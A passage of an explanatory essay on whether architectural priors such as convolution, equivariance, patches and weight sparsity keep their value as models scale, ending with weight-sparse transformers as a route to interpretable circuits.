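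The history of network architecture fits the loss premise less well. Sutton's example of success in computer vision is networks that use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but these are the type of structure that should disappear if the loss premise is right. A year later, Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed that transformers could match convolutional networks given enough data, so the trend toward less built-in structure did continue. But Sutton's main test is whether a method can make good use of growing computation, and some built-in structure helps with that. Weight sharing, for example, lets a network learn from every position in an image at once.

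Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". If that is true of trained networks, they will be hard to interpret whatever their architecture. This objection is separate from the one about lost structure.

### Ten language architectures

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether the best architecture changes with scale. They trained more than 100 language models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using ten architectures. The table gives scores for four of the architectures on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The small models have 60 to 79 million parameters, and the large ones have 2.2 to 2.9 billion.

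| Architecture | How tokens exchange information | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | attention | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | attention and convolution | 66.2 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | convolution | 59.9 | 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | learned weights that are the same for every text | 55.1 | 58.9 |

Convolution builds in the assumption that nearby words matter most. The Evolved Transformer, which uses some convolution, was slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the small size but fell behind it at the large one, as the loss premise would predict. However, MLP-Mixer did worst of all, even though it doesn't make this assumption and neither does the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer may have done best because attention can link any two words and computes the links afresh for each text. Removing an assumption helps a model scale only if what replaces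 it is flexible in a useful way.

Tay and colleagues also fitted a slope for how quickly each architecture's predictions improved with computation. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, although other architectures sometimes beat it at a given size. Tay and colleagues advise caution about spending heavily on architectures that change attention drastically.

Later developments suggest that these slopes are only a rough guide. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, had a slope of just 0.23, but developers now widely use mixtures of experts. Tay and colleagues had warned that they had scaled their largest Switch model poorly. Hybrid models, which use little attention, have also become common.

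### Plain networks with more data

Bachmann and colleagues asked how far scale can make up for missing structure. They flattened each 64-by-64-pixel image into a list of 12,288 numbers, whose order makes no difference to a plain network.

Bachmann and colleagues' best plain network scored 75.4% on CIFAR-10 without extra data. A larger one that first trained on 12 million labelled images scored 94.2%, slightly better than a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 alone (93.2%). On ImageNet, the larger network scored 43.3%, or 51.5% when the researchers averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each image. They conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. Their results support this for CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, but on ImageNet the plain network was far behind ResNet-18's 69.7%.

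The training data also supplied some of the missing structure. The researchers randomly cropped and flipped the images during training, and blended pairs of them. These changes led the networks to learn more localized features, and leaving them out reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of one pretrained network from 91.5% to 69.9%. Cropping an image requires knowing which pixels are neighbours, so if someone had shuffled the pixels first, the researchers would have had to recover the grid before cropping. Training therefore relied on a grid that wasn't built into the network. People who train a model can still know and use a prior that its architecture lacks.

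Plain networks also need more data. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computation is best used on about 4.5 times as many images and a network 2.2 times as large. For transformer language models, the usual estimate is about 3.2 times for each. Weak priors are therefore most attractive where data are plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) similarly reports that convolutional networks' activations matched activity in the primate visual system well even before training, while networks with weaker priors needed more data to catch up.

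Pixel transformers have come much closer than plain networks to matching conventional vision models, but they remove only locality and keep weight sharing. Nguyen and colleagues think removing both is not yet feasible.

### Built-in symmetry

Some priors may keep their value however large the model becomes. A network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in the set and every input x. If g is a quarter turn, then rotating a scene and predicting what happens next gives the same result as predicting first and rotating the prediction. An equivariant network has this property for any weights, while an ordinary network has to learn it.

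Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two types on simulated collisions between solid objects. One model was a fairly ordinary transformer. The other was a transformer equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. With C as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the lowest errors they could expect were

L_ordinary = 1.03 / C^0.268

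L_equivariant = 0.14 / C^0.236

At every compute budget tested, from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, the equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary model's. The ordinary model might never catch up, because the difference between the exponents in the two models' formulas is within the margin of error. If the formulas held at larger budgets, it would catch up at about 10^27 operations, but that is 100 million times the largest budget tested.

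When data were scarce, randomly rotating and shifting the training examples made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the equivariant one, if it trained on them for thousands of passes. The equivariant model also ran less efficiently on real hardware. Two models with the same number of operations could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, so the equivariant model's practical advantage is uncertain. Brehmer and colleagues also built into both models the assumption that solid objects keep their shape, so the ordinary transformer had priors too.

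A later study found a larger benefit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They fitted the error as F / C^γ, so a larger γ means that the error falls faster as computation grows:

| Model | Built-in treatment of geometry | γ | Error left after ten times the computation |
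|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | none | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | more detailed quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN therefore grows with scale, the opposite of what Sutton's argument would suggest. The models ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours on identical processors. The four models differ in more than symmetry, but increasing the detail of the geometric quantities within eSEN also made its error fall faster. Rewarding an unconstrained network for respecting the symmetry did not make its error fall faster. The study's main limitation is its scale, since each model had to fit on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

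These results may differ from those in vision because the symmetry is exact. Rotating a molecule never changes its energy, so assuming this symmetry won't hinder a model, however much data it has. The assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together is usually right but has exceptions, which a flexible model can eventually learn. Still, developers do not always build in exact symmetries. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, chose a non-equivariant architecture. Studies of physics refute a general law that priors lose their value, but they don't show which priors language models will keep, because language has no obvious counterpart to rotation.

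### The cost of removing structure

Computation also gives developers a reason to keep structure. If an image is S pixels wide and each patch is p pixels wide, a vision transformer has (S/p)² tokens, and attention computes a score for each of (S/p)⁴ pairs. For a 224 by 224 image:

- With 16 by 16 patches, there are 196 tokens and 38,416 pairs.
- With single pixels, there are 50,176 tokens and 2,517,630,976 pairs.

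With 256 times as many tokens, the number of token pairs rises by a factor of 65,536. Total computation rises less because computation in the rest of the transformer grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. In a standard vision transformer with 768 channels, a whole layer needs about 2,900 times as many multiplications.

Nguyen and colleagues describe patches as trading some quality for efficiency. They note that language models can now handle up to a million tokens, so training on every pixel of an ordinary photograph may soon be practical. Later researchers have trained vision models on 50,176 single-pixel tokens. But a developer with 2,900 times as much computation could instead use it for a larger model or more data. Patches will disappear from leading models only if removing them is a better use of that computation, and the small gains in accuracy so far make that doubtful.

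This suggests a narrower version of the loss premise: as computation grows, models tend to lose structure that only encodes knowledge about the data, but are more likely to keep structure that also saves computation. Patches and tokenizers both encode such knowledge and save computation. Tokenizers save it by shortening a text before the most computationally intensive part of the model processes it.

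### What recent designs keep, drop and add

The published designs in use or under development in 2026 do not show a steady loss of structure:

| Design | Drops or weakens | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | one feed-forward block for all tokens | one row per token | a recorded choice of experts |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrence | attention weights in most layers | one row per token, in order | a memory of fixed size |
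| Learned byte groups | fixed rules for splitting text | reading order | boundaries the model computes |
| Looped model | a separate layer for each step | one row per token | numbered loops |
| Diffusion language model | left-to-right writing | numbered positions | numbered denoising steps |

All five designs keep a position axis. Each drops or weakens something that a particular tool relies on, such as attention weights or the link between a layer and a single step. Each also adds something that a researcher can record. Models that accept images often use a vision encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which keeps a grid of patches.

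Outsiders know much less about the closed models that matter most, because their developers generally don't publish full architectures. Most public information about GPT-6 Astra's architecture, for example, comes from press reports and remarks by OpenAI staff. A leading laboratory could have dropped a structure that every published design keeps, and outside researchers might not find out for some time.

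### Training most weights to be zero

Developers can also add structure to make a model easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by training small transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero:

1. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero.
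2. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.
3. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. To do so, they learned an on-off switch for every neuron and channel, and replaced the activation of each one that was off with its average value.

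When most of a model's weights are zero, each neuron can exchange information with only a few residual stream channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them. Sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because a random rotation of the channels would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the coordinates can no longer be changed arbitrarily.

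Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit in the sparse model closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

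Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and confirmed that the model then closes nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new error is strong evidence for an explanation. However, this circuit is harder to isolate because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

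The added structure in these models is on the channel axis, where ordinary transformers have the least. Most of the models had no position embeddings, and leaving them out hardly affected how well the models predicted text. In some earlier models, though, learned position embeddings led to sparser attention patterns and made the models easier to interpret.

### Explaining single weights

Small circuits for selected tasks do not show whether the rest of a sparse model is understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore sampled individual nonzero weights. They deleted each weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a speech verb".

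To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's error from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the error down to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should then make little difference. A rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, with at most 25% left for the other places, and could apply to no more than half of all positions. The researchers then checked each rule on ten new samples of text:

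| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold, but more than 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. Even when a weight has a rule, the rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

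### Whether legible models can compete

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They see room for improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The sparse story model compromises by combining a sparse core with an ordinary output layer, which reduces the loss in ability.

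Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in 2023, adds spatial structure to a network by giving every neuron a position and penalising each connection in proportion to its strength and length. During training, it also swaps neurons to shorten their connections. Neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other, a layout that networks normally lack. The original demonstrations used small networks and simple tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would be practical in a large language model.

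Developers are more likely to adopt legible structure if it also reduces the computation a model needs. Mixtures of experts spread because they save computation, and Herbst and colleagues' results suggest that they may also make single neurons easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining the two approaches in a sparse mixture of experts.

Even if sparse models can't compete with ordinary ones, they may help explain them. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, using learned maps called bridges to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted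 string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.
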